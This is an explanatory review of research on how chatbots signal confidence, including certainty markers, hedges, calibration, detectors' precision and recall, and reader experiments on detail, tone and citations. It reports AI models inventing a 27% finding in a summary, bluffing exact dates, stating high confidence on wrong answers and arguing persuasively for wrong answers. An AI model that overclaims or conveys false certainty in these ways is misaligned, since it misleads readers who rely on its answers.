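# Detecting Signs of Confidence in Chatbot Answers and Getting Models to State Their Own Caveats

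## Signs of certainty in a chatbot's answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually answer in fluent prose, with exact figures, firm statements and references to sources. These features make an answer look reliable, but they appear in false answers as well as true ones. Researchers have built tools that detect these features and compare them with evidence, or with signs of the language model's own uncertainty. Researchers are also trying to get models to state the limits of their answers, for instance that a search found nothing or that a fact may be out of date.

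In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), the academic Sam Illingworth describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a research paper he had co-written. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The summary also gave the wrong year. The paper, *Rhyme and reason* (Illingworth and Jack, 2018), is a qualitative study that never examined memory, and the 27% figure does not appear in it. Illingworth and Jack ran poetry workshops on environmental change for 26 community members and nine experts, working with one community group in Manchester and another in Bristol. They then interpreted the poems to learn how the participants experienced environmental change.

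That one false sentence has three confidence signatures, meaning visible features that make an answer look reliable. The figure suggests that somebody measured something. The verb "proved" leaves no room for doubt. And the sentence credits its finding to a named source, which in this case exists, so a reader who only looked up the title would have come away reassured. Illingworth writes that a figure like 27% "makes a sentence feel checked", and caught the error only through having written the paper. (How far such features change what readers believe is a question for experiments on readers.)

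Illingworth reports that newer models have almost stopped inventing references, and that their usual fault is now a summary that claims more than its source does. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes a broader study of the models of 2025, in which Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined almost 5,000 summaries from ten models and found inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases. People overclaim too. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026) reports that, on average, 46% of 194,631 cross-sectional articles used causal language in the title or abstract, although such articles observe their subjects at a single point in time and so can rarely establish a cause. A strong verb in a chatbot's summary may therefore come straight from the source.

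### Claims, markers and caveats

A claim is a statement in an answer that a reader can check as true or false by itself. The sentence about poetry contains at least two: that the paper studied memory and that it found a gain of 27%. Splitting an answer into claims takes judgement. Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025), in *WildClaims*, ran two automatic methods on the same 3,000 real ChatGPT conversations. One extracted 31,108 claims and the other 90,797. The percentage of claims reported as wrong therefore depends partly on the method used to extract them.

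A certainty marker is a word or phrase that signals how sure the speaker is. For example, "undoubtedly" strengthens a claim and "possibly" weakens it. A caveat names a specific limit on the answer, such as a failed search, an old source or an inference. "Poetry possibly boosts memory by 27%" would hardly have improved on the original sentence, whereas the caveat "the paper contains no memory test" would have prevented the error.

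A false or unsupported claim that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word for plausible falsehoods. They observe that a bluff tends to be specific, such as "September 30" when an honest guess would be "Sometime in autumn", and they attribute bluffing partly to tests that reward guessing.

### Three questions about the same claim

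Another example from Kalai and colleagues shows why it matters what a detector detects. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

Readers can ask whether a claim looks certain, whether the model is sure of it, and whether it is supported. All three answers looked certain, since each gave an exact date with no hedge. The model was evidently not sure, or it would have given the same date each time. None of the dates was supported, but somebody had to know the real birthday to establish that. A tool can be good at answering any one of these questions and no help with the other two.

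How certain a claim looks depends on its wording, so software can judge it from the text alone, but the task is still difficult. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) tested word lists against sentences that other researchers had labelled by hand. The lists found 66% of the hedges and 49% of the attributions (phrases that identify who made a statement). Adding more words helped little, because no list covers every English way to say "I am not sure" or "someone told me". In a smaller test on 200 sentences per task, a language model that judged one sentence at a time found more than the word list did, by 17 percentage points for hedges and 15 for attributions.

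Researchers have to measure a model's confidence separately from the wording of its answer. They can read the probability the model assigns to the answer, repeat the question and see whether the answers agree, or ask the model to rate its own confidence. These measures may not match. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) compared the probability behind an answer with the model's own rating in four models and found only a modest correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4. Users ordinarily see neither the probability nor the rating. They see how assertive the language is, as Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*.

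A model is calibrated when its expressed confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers and asked them to match each one to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. DeepSeek V4 reported 88% confidence on average but got only 23% right. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, reporting 67% and getting 94% right. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence of 64% nearly matched its accuracy of 63%.

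A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy on average without helping a reader pick out its mistakes. For example, a model that reports 64% for every answer will look calibrated if it is right 64% of the time, but its wrong answers get the same rating as its right ones. For five of Lee's six models, answers with higher stated confidence were no more likely to be right, and in some cases they were more likely to be wrong. Lee's evidence is very limited, since it comes from three short texts on one topic, but *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports something similar for multiple-choice questions, where confidence was largely independent of accuracy.

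Whether a claim is supported depends on evidence outside the sentence, and on which evidence is used. Kwon gives the example of an AI agent that hears "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" and stores in its memory that Alice rose to administrator status on 3 August 2026. Alice may well have been promoted, but the stored sentence goes beyond the hearsay it rests on, and a later step might give Alice access because of it. The choice of source and edition also matters. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an audit of 606 flagged instances in medical answers attributed 37 to mismatched guideline versions and another 50 to differences between sources.

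A tool that reports only that a claim looks certain is mainly useful for finding claims to check. Joko and colleagues call a claim check-worthy if it merits verification against outside sources, whether or not it is true. "Cows drink water" does not qualify. Their human annotators judged 40% of a sample from one extraction method check-worthy, and 64% of a sample from the other. Exact claims are good candidates because they are easy to test (anyone with the paper open can search it for "27") and because people tend to repeat them. But true claims can also be exact. For example, "Illingworth and Jack published the paper in 2018" is correct, and it has a figure, a flat verb and a named source.

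### Precision and recall

A detector can be judged by its precision, the share of flagged claims that really are faulty, and its recall, the share of all faulty claims that it flags. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured both for a tool, built on GPT-5, that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. Human reviewers confirmed 263 of 316 flagged mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows how many mistakes a real paper contains, so the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers. The tool found 60% of them.

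In an invented example, an answer contains 100 claims, 40 of them with figures. Ten claims are wrong, and seven of those have figures. A simple detector flags every claim that has a figure.

| Invented example | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a figure (flagged) | 7 | 33 | 40 |
| Without a figure (not flagged) | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Recall is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Precision is 7 out of 40, or 17.5%, so 33 of the 40 flags fall on correct claims. The detector would be terrible at judging whether a claim is wrong, but it is fairly useful for choosing which claims to check, because a claim with a figure is three and a half times as likely to be wrong as one without (17.5% against 5%). Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes. At that rate, checking the 40 flagged claims takes 80 minutes and finds seven errors,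 about one every 11 minutes. Checking all 100 claims takes 200 minutes and finds ten errors, or one every 20 minutes.

A better tool could then examine only the 40 flagged claims and dismiss most of the false alarms. That would raise precision, but recall could not exceed 70%, because the three wrong claims without figures are not among those 40.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose the model improves until only one claim in 100 is wrong, and that claim contains a figure. The same detector now has perfect recall but a precision of 2.5%. Something similar happened with *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system of AI agents that writes and checks scientific papers. The first version of its number checker caught the one real error in a set of test papers but also flagged 157 of the 528 numbers that people had judged correct, for a precision of about 0.6%. Revisions cut the false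 alarms to 47, which still leaves precision near 2%. Low precision will probably become more common among crude detectors as models make fewer mistakes.

A share like seven in ten also doesn't carry over from one kind of task to another. In the cardiology audit, wrong numeric thresholds made up 42.4% of the confirmed errors. *HalluScore* (2026), a test of question answering, likewise found that numbers and names were the most common faults in partly wrong answers. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) found nearly the opposite. It tested three AI tools with questions about 300 documents on the TikTok litigation, and 12 of the 40 responses contained at least one hallucination. Most of the errors involved no invented numbers or names. A detector that looked for figures would have missed nearly all of these, because the tools instead described a document's purpose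 or audience without any basis in its text, or turned a senator's opinion into a statement of fact.

### Flagging an answer or changing how the model writes

A detector of this sort checks an answer after the model has written it. It doesn't change the text, and someone has to review the flags. In the cardiology audit, 235 of the 606 flagged instances were the checker's own errors and 284 were true hallucinations.

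The alternative is to change what the model writes. The bluntest way is to let it abstain, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and it got 63.7% right when it had to choose an answer. They then let it abstain and falsely warned it that some questions might have no correct answer. The model abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose to 69.1%. Wrong answers fell from 363 to 134, but right answers fell from 637 to 300, so the model lost about one and a half right answers for every wrong one it avoided.

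Often only one detail in a long answer is doubtful. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes making only the uncertain parts vaguer, so that a doubtful exact date might become a decade. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) similarly edits claims in a finished draft, an approach between flagging claims and changing the model. Its main experiment covered 11,705 claims drafted by GPT-5.4.

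Developers can also change the model's behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which they score its outputs and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The result depends heavily on what the score counts. If it simply penalised figures, a model could score well by leaving them all out. In the invented answer, that would remove 33 correct figures along with the seven errors, and the model would be no better at distinguishing between them.

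## How figures, citations and tone change what readers believe

Illingworth had co-written the paper and so could see that the 27% figure was false, but most readers have only the answer to judge by. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with 304 people in the United States, for which they registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They varied how much detail an AI answer contained and how sure it sounded, then measured how far people moved towards the AI's position.

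### Detail and tone

Each participant judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. The factual claims came from real search questions, and the opinions came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post views for others to dispute. Participants first moved a slider between 0% and 100% to show how likely they thought a claim was to be true, or how much they agreed with an opinion. They could not leave it at 50%. They then read an AI answer and moved the slider again.

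Wu and colleagues defined detail by counting citations, statistics and key facts (separate factual statements):

| | Citations | Key facts | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low detail | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| High detail | 2 or more | 2 or more | 2 or more |

Tone depended on certainty markers. A hedged answer (low confidence, in the paper's terms) contained a phrase such as "might" or "it is not clear". A definitive answer (high confidence) contained one such as "undoubtedly" or "I am confident", and a neutral answer (medium confidence) contained neither. With two levels of detail and three tones, each answer had six versions. A language model wrote them all, with instructions to change the tone but not the content. Every participant saw all six kinds.

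To measure the effect, the researchers subtracted 50 from each slider reading, so that a positive number means "true" or "agree" and a negative number means "false" or "disagree". A *belief switch* occurs when the readings before and after the answer have opposite signs. The *belief shift* is

belief shift = a × (reading after − reading before),

where a is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it.

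Suppose a reader gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, the AI supports the claim, and the reader then moves the slider to 65%. Relative to the 50% midpoint, the readings are −20 and 15. This is a belief switch because the signs differ. The belief shift is 1 × (15 − (−20)) = 35. Another reader goes from 30% to 45%. That reader still thinks the claim is false, so there is no switch, but there is a belief shift of 15, which an experiment that recorded only final verdicts would miss.

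The regressions controlled for task type, how sure participants were at the start, whether they thought the AI agreed with them, and how many answers they had already seen. Each comparison was against a hedged answer with little detail.

| Change to the answer | Coefficient for belief switch | Odds of a switch | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| High detail instead of low | 0.87 | 2.4 times as high | +3.7 points |
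| Neutral tone instead of hedged | 0.76 | 2.1 times as high | +5.8 points |
| Definitive tone instead of hedged | Not significant | No clear change | +3.4 points |

Beliefs shifted by an average of 10.6 points after hedged answers, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after definitive ones. Detail and tone did not interact significantly, and beliefs changed most after answers that were both detailed and neutral. Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfident wording puts readers off, which is plausible, but their regressions compare definitive answers with hedged ones rather than neutral ones. The difference between neutral and definitive answers is therefore less certain than the difference between neutral and hedged ones.

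A detector that looks only for certainty words would miss the most persuasive answers in Wu and colleagues' experiment, which were neutral and contained none. Neutral answers are also common. The model in that experiment left out hedges unless the researchers asked for them, and in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. A detector of persuasive answers would have to count citations, facts and statistics too. However, Wu and colleagues increased all three together, so we can't tell from their results which one made the answers more persuasive, or whether the extra length did.

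In the fact-checking task, the AI was always right, although participants did not know this. Moving towards the AI's answers therefore tended to make them more accurate, and the share of correct verdicts rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. This means the experiment can measure the AI's influence but not over-reliance, which is accepting a wrong AI answer.

The results show one way that hedging can do harm. Across both tasks, participants moved away from the AI's position after 22.7% of hedged answers, compared with 17.6% of neutral ones. Some of them had misread which side the AI was on. When the AI was right, moving away from its position took participants further from the correct answer.

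### Citations and explanations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested citations separately from other kinds of detail. Their 303 participants each typed ten of their own questions into a website, which returned ChatGPT answers of at most three sentences. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants got relevant links, taken from the top Google results for the answer, while others got links chosen at random from those for earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

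Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression, adding citations raised trust by 0.394 points. Making the citations random lowered it by 0.268, so random citations still raised trust by about 0.13 points.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but the evidence for this is weak. The measured gain is tiny, at 0.13 on a ten-point scale, and the two estimates being compared each have a standard error of about 0.09. The analysis also treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten of them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The evidence that relevant citations raise trust is better, though that effect is modest too.

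Participants seldom checked the links, which may be why random ones could raise trust. A link's address appeared only when a participant held the mouse over its number. About 42% of the participants who had citations did this at least once, but they did it for fewer than 10% of the answers with citations. When participants looked at a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 against 7.73, not significant). Finding an irrelevant link did not significantly lower their trust in later answers.

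Ding and colleagues measured trust without recording whether the answers were right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues controlled accuracy in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional model called Theta that was right half the time. Some responses came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

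| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(Participants agreed more with bare answers when they were wrong because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources on their own were more useful, since they raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and cut agreement with wrong ones by 10. All the sources were real and relevant, unlike the random links in Ding and colleagues' experiment, so a reader who opened one had a good chance of finding the right answer. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared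 with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them.

Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the model is right. If readers always behaved as they did here, they would get more questions right with sources alone when the model is right less than about 57% of the time, and with both when it is more accurate. With a model that is right 90% of the time, they would get about 74% of questions right with both and 69% with sources alone.

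Exact figures can also expose an error. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, one answer said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. People agreed with the self-contradictory wrong answers less often than with the consistent ones (69.7% versus 83.3%), but most people still accepted them.

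### Hedges on right and wrong answers

Experiments on readers have mainly tested general hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", so they provide only indirect evidence of how a specific caveat such as "my search found no study of this" affects readers.

In an earlier experiment, Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could search the web or use any other source. One group had no AI help. The other three saw answers based on output from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half of these answers were wrong. One of the three groups saw no hedges. The other two saw hedges on half the answers, with one group seeing first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other seeing impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so right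 and wrong answers were equally likely to have one.

When the groups are compared, first-person hedges seem to help without any downside. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 47.8% of the time with these hedges and 33.0% without them. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy less, to 40.1%. When the AI was right, participants answered correctly 90.2% of the time with first-person hedges and 88.5% without them.

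But hedges reduced acceptance of right answers too, as a comparison of hedged and unhedged answers within each group shows. When the AI was right, a first-person hedge cut participants' accuracy by three or four percentage points, and an impersonal hedge cut it by almost 12. When the AI was wrong, first-person hedges raised accuracy by about 8 points and impersonal ones by 15. The group averages hide the cost because participants did better than the no-hedge group on the right answers that carried no hedge. (Kim and colleagues describe this breakdown as exploratory.)

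The hedges helped on balance in this experiment, where half the AI's answers were wrong, but hedging every answer would do more harm than good with an accurate model. Suppose a model gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, all with a first-person hedge. If readers reacted as they did in the experiment, they would lose about three right answers and avoid less than one wrong one.

Hedging had two other limits. Participants who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again, scoring 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges. Wrong answers also still misled people who saw the hedges. On questions the AI got wrong, the first-person group was right 47.8% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people with no AI help.

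The obvious remedy is for a model to hedge only when its confidence in an answer is low. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) examined this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using 301 people and three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. They first showed people the models' ordinary explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

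People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, people rated the right one higher only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information that the text did not convey to readers.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations of different lengths that said "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence fell with each step down in certainty. Their confidence rose with length, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that some of the effect of detail in Wu and colleagues' experiment may have come from length alone.

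The models expressed doubt because they were told to, whatever their real confidence, so they cast doubt on right answers as well as wrong ones. A model told to express doubt may also invent a reason for it. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

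The researchers simulated well-placed hedges by keeping only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this simulation, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Matched wording would still cast doubt on some right answers, because the models' internal confidence is an imperfect guide to whether an answer is right.

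Yet people's answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, even with matched wording, mostly because they lacked the knowledge to do better. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. In Kim and colleagues' 2024 study, participants could look elsewhere for the answer. In the first-person group, the share who reported doing their own web search rose from 23% for unhedged answers to 34% for hedged ones. A hedge is probably much more useful to a reader who has some other way to find the answer.

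*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared hedges placed only on wrong descriptions with hedges based on an AI partner's own uncertainty. With the first kind, acceptance of correct descriptions went from 79% to 74%, which was not a significant change. With the second, hedges fell on 29 wrong descriptions and 13 correct ones, a precision of 69%. Acceptance then dropped by 16 percentage points on the wrong descriptions that carried a hedge and by 18 points on correct descriptions overall. Neither drop was statistically significant, and the experiment had too few cases to establish how much misplaced hedges reduce acceptance of correct descriptions. But it suggests that a detector's false alarms may lead people to reject correct information.

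Attaching uncertainty cues to specific parts of an answer creates other problems. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared cues for single tokens (words or parts of words), for relations between items in an answer, and for the answer as a whole. Token-level cues made people agree with the AI more but no better at finding errors. This may be because marking a few words as doubtful makes the rest look safe. Relation-level cues did not increase agreement, but people who saw them clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They also reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. If people rely on such cues instead of checking, they could be worse off when a cue misses an error.

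### Trust without feedback

Readers might not need hedges if they could learn from experience which chatbots to distrust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that readers can learn this, but only when someone tells them the right answers.

In one experiment, students discussed four reasoning questions with an assistant built on GPT-4.5, which always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In a fifth conversation, it argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of (95% confident on average). Among students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 67%, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Among students who got no such feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which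 is not a significant difference.

Students were even easier to persuade when they were already unsure. In another experiment, students again received no feedback, and the final question was one they had low confidence in. The assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 89% of them, and the one that had always been right persuaded 90%.

These rates are probably higher than an ordinary chatbot would achieve, because the researchers told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible. The argument itself also mattered. In the experiment with confident students, a message stating only the assistant's answer persuaded 17%, while a full conversation persuaded 42%. This fits the finding that explanations make people more likely to accept wrong answers.

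Jones and colleagues did not test caveats, but they told the students who had conversations that the advisor might sometimes be wrong and that they should think critically. Because all of these students got the same warning, its effect is unknown, but many of them still gave up a correct answer.

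## Comparing certainty words with a model's real confidence

Readers react to hedges, so it matters whether a model's hedges contain any information. To find out, researchers first have to detect the certainty markers in its answers. They can then compare them with how often the answers are right, or with another measure of how sure the model seems.

### Phrase lists and assertiveness scores

The simplest detector is a list of phrases. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, built one from the answers of nine models available in 2023, including versions of GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude. They gave each model 284 multiple-choice questions with 49 different prompts, 40 of which asked it to express its certainty. They read the answers, wrote search patterns for phrases that expressed certainty or doubt, and checked random samples by hand. After six rounds of this, the patterns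 were more than 90% accurate. The list had 76 phrases that strengthen a claim, most often "I am confident", and 105 that weaken one, most often "I'm not sure".

A list like this is easy to run and inspect, but it can misread a phrase that contains a shorter one. For example, "completely certain" strengthens a claim and "not completely certain" weakens it, but a simple search for the first phrase also matches the second. A list is also no help when an answer contains no markers, and most answers have none. When the prompt did not ask for certainty or reasoning, only 5% of answers had any marker.

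Another approach is to train a model to score how assertive a whole passage sounds. Ghafouri and colleagues did this in 2024 with 800 texts from five sources: arguments written to persuade, newspaper comments, Reddit debates, science communication, and a Llama model's explanations of political claims. Fourteen people rated the texts, and the researchers trained GPT-4o to predict their ratings. Its mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and human scores) was less than half that of earlier methods, one of which relied on individual words.

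The advantage shrank on unfamiliar kinds of text. When the researchers trained the scorer on four sources and tested it on the fifth, its error averaged 1.08 on their standardised scale, about 37% lower than the 1.71 for an earlier scorer built for news and science writing. A Llama model they added in 2025 did better, at 0.87.

Ghafouri and colleagues then compared assertiveness with the model's internal certainty. They had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true, explain each verdict and rate its own uncertainty. They adjusted these ratings using statements with known answers. The correlation between internal certainty and the assertiveness of the explanations was only 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

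They also collected 1,868 ratings from 467 people to check whether the scorer agreed with ordinary readers, and found a moderate correlation of 0.59. In this survey, the correlation between internal certainty and predicted assertiveness was just 0.05. That figure exaggerates the problem, because two of the three versions of each explanation were rewritten at the researchers' request to sound more or less assertive, regardless of the model's certainty. For the original versions alone, the correlation was 0.14, which is still very low.

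### How often answers with a given marker are right

A model's certainty words could be informative even if people misread them. Suppose a model's answers were nearly always right when they included "perhaps". The word would mislead readers, but software that accounted for this pattern could treat it as a sign of reliability.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this idea by giving each marker a value:

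marker confidence = correct answers containing the marker ÷ all answers containing the marker.

If a model writes "fairly certain" in 50 answers and 40 of them are right, the marker confidence of "fairly certain" is 80%. The researchers told seven models, including GPT-4o, to put one certainty marker in each answer to questions from seven datasets covering common sense, mathematics, medicine, law and general knowledge. They calculated the markers' values on one part of a dataset, then used them to predict accuracy on the rest of it and on the other six datasets. For comparison, they asked the models to state their confidence as a number.

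| Source of the confidence estimate | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| Marker values from the same dataset | 8.2 points |
| Marker values from a different dataset | 17.7 points |
| A number stated by the model | 16.6 points |

The markers were fairly informative on familiar questions, but the comparison favours them there because the researchers took the markers' values from answers they had already graded. On new kinds of question, the error more than doubled, and asking the model for a number worked better for six of the seven models.

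The main reason seems to be that a marker's value depends on how hard the questions are. On datasets where a model did well overall, its answers with any given marker also tended to be right more often (the average correlation was 0.76). The markers' ranking by accuracy also varied between datasets (the average rank correlation was 0.21), so "likely" could signal a more accurate answer than "possibly" on one dataset and a less accurate one on another. Some of this variation could be noise, because a value based on ten answers can easily be off by 23 points. But the rank correlation was still 0.21 when Liu and colleagues kept only markers that appeared at least 100 times. Larger models tended to rank the markers more consistently, though none had a rank correlation as high as 0.4.

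Liu and colleagues also fault the models for having few markers with an accuracy below 10%, meaning that answers using the marker were right less than 10% of the time. This criticism seems too strict, since a model that guessed on yes-or-no questions would be right about half the time.

### The same "probably" on two tasks

Suppose a model writes "probably" in 100 answers about history and 100 about tax, and 85 of the history answers and 55 of the tax answers are right. A detector scores all of them with a fixed list of the probability people take each word to mean. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides one such list, which combines earlier studies of how people interpret 115 phrases. It gives "probable" a value of 68%.

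| Invented example | Right | Wrong | Fixed list's estimate | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" on history | 85 | 15 | 68% | 17 points too low |
| "Probably" on tax | 55 | 45 | 68% | 13 points too high |

If the detector flags every answer with an estimate below 70%, it flags all 200. Only 60 of those are wrong, so precision is 30%. If it flags answers below 60%, it flags none and misses all 60 errors. No threshold can separate the wrong answers from the right ones, because the list gives all 200 the same estimate.

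Separate values for the two tasks would fix this. With a threshold of 70%, the detector would flag only the tax answers. It would find 45 of the 60 errors, for a recall of 75% and a precision of 45%. A single value learned from both tasks would be 70%, which is correct on average but 15 points off on each task, so it would not work.

A fixed list can also rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose a model's history answers marked "possibly" are right 70% of the time, but the list puts "possibly" at 38%. A reader using the list would check those answers before the tax answers marked "probably", even though the tax answers are wrong more often.

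Estimating separate values for each task to within about five points requires roughly 200 graded answers per marker. A company that uses a model for one narrow job could collect these, but someone asking a general chatbot about whatever comes to mind could not.

People disagree about what certainty words mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. The meaning also depends on context. People take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if the two are equally common.

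### Models' own use of markers

Duan and colleagues replaced the human values for uncertainty phrases with values fitted to each model. They gave the models a list of phrases to use, graded the answers, and looked for the values that best predicted which answers were right. Because some phrases were rare, they pulled the values of similarly worded phrases towards each other.

They judged both lists by how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. In their first test, the human list beat guessing in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the human list's result was 41%, meaning that wrong answers tended to score slightly higher than right ones. Fitted values raised this to about 60%, which is still poor.

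The fitted values for GPT-4o on science questions differ a lot from the human ones:

| Phrase | Human value | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

The last column is safer to read as a ranking, because its values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, so the researchers probably rescaled them. Reading them as probabilities would be a mistake, since that would mean GPT-4o was wrong every time it wrote "likely". The ranking is still strange by human standards, since "I think" was a better sign of a right answer than "almost certain" or "very likely".

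Models also differ in how well their use of strengthening and weakening markers matches the correctness of their answers. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found results ranging from a perfect match to a reversed relationship.

All these comparisons use right and wrong answers. A model might instead use its markers to express its own confidence consistently, and simply be wrong about how much it knows. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. They asked each question several times and had another model check whether the repeated answers contradicted each sentence of the original. If 5 of 20 repeats contradict a sentence, the model's confidence in it is 75%. A marker's value is the average confidence of the sentences that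 contain it. (This measures consistency rather than truth, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time counts as confident.)

The results resemble those of 2025. Within a dataset, a marker's value predicted the model's confidence with an average error of about 12 percentage points. Across datasets, the error rose to about 20 points. GPT-5's error rose from 11 points to 26, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose only from 8 to 12.

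The order of the markers looked more stable than it had in 2025, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. However, Liu and Cohan counted having no hedge as a marker. When they removed it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, although one small model showed no drop. Most of the stable information therefore came from whether the model hedged at all, with much less coming from its choice of hedge, such as "perhaps" or "likely".

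A detector could probably label sentences as hedged or unhedged and lose little by ignoring finer distinctions. But the lack of a hedge is weak evidence that a claim is true, since most of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* had no hedges.

Prompting did not sharpen the distinctions between markers. When Liu and Cohan told four of the models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty, the values of the different markers moved closer together in all four. In earlier work, which judged wording by how people read it, the same instruction had made models' wording fit their confidence better.

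### How human ratings discourage hedging

When Zhou and colleagues asked models to express certainty or explain their reasoning, 20% of answers contained strengthening markers and 14% contained weakening ones. The markers were somewhat informative, since answers with strengthening markers were right 53% of the time and those with weakening markers 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But the models were still badly overconfident, because 47% of the answers with strengthening markers were wrong.

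Zhou and colleagues traced part of this to training on human preferences, in which people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model to predict what people will prefer, then use its scores in reinforcement learning. In the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, models without this training used more weakening markers than strengthening ones, while models with it used more strengthening markers.

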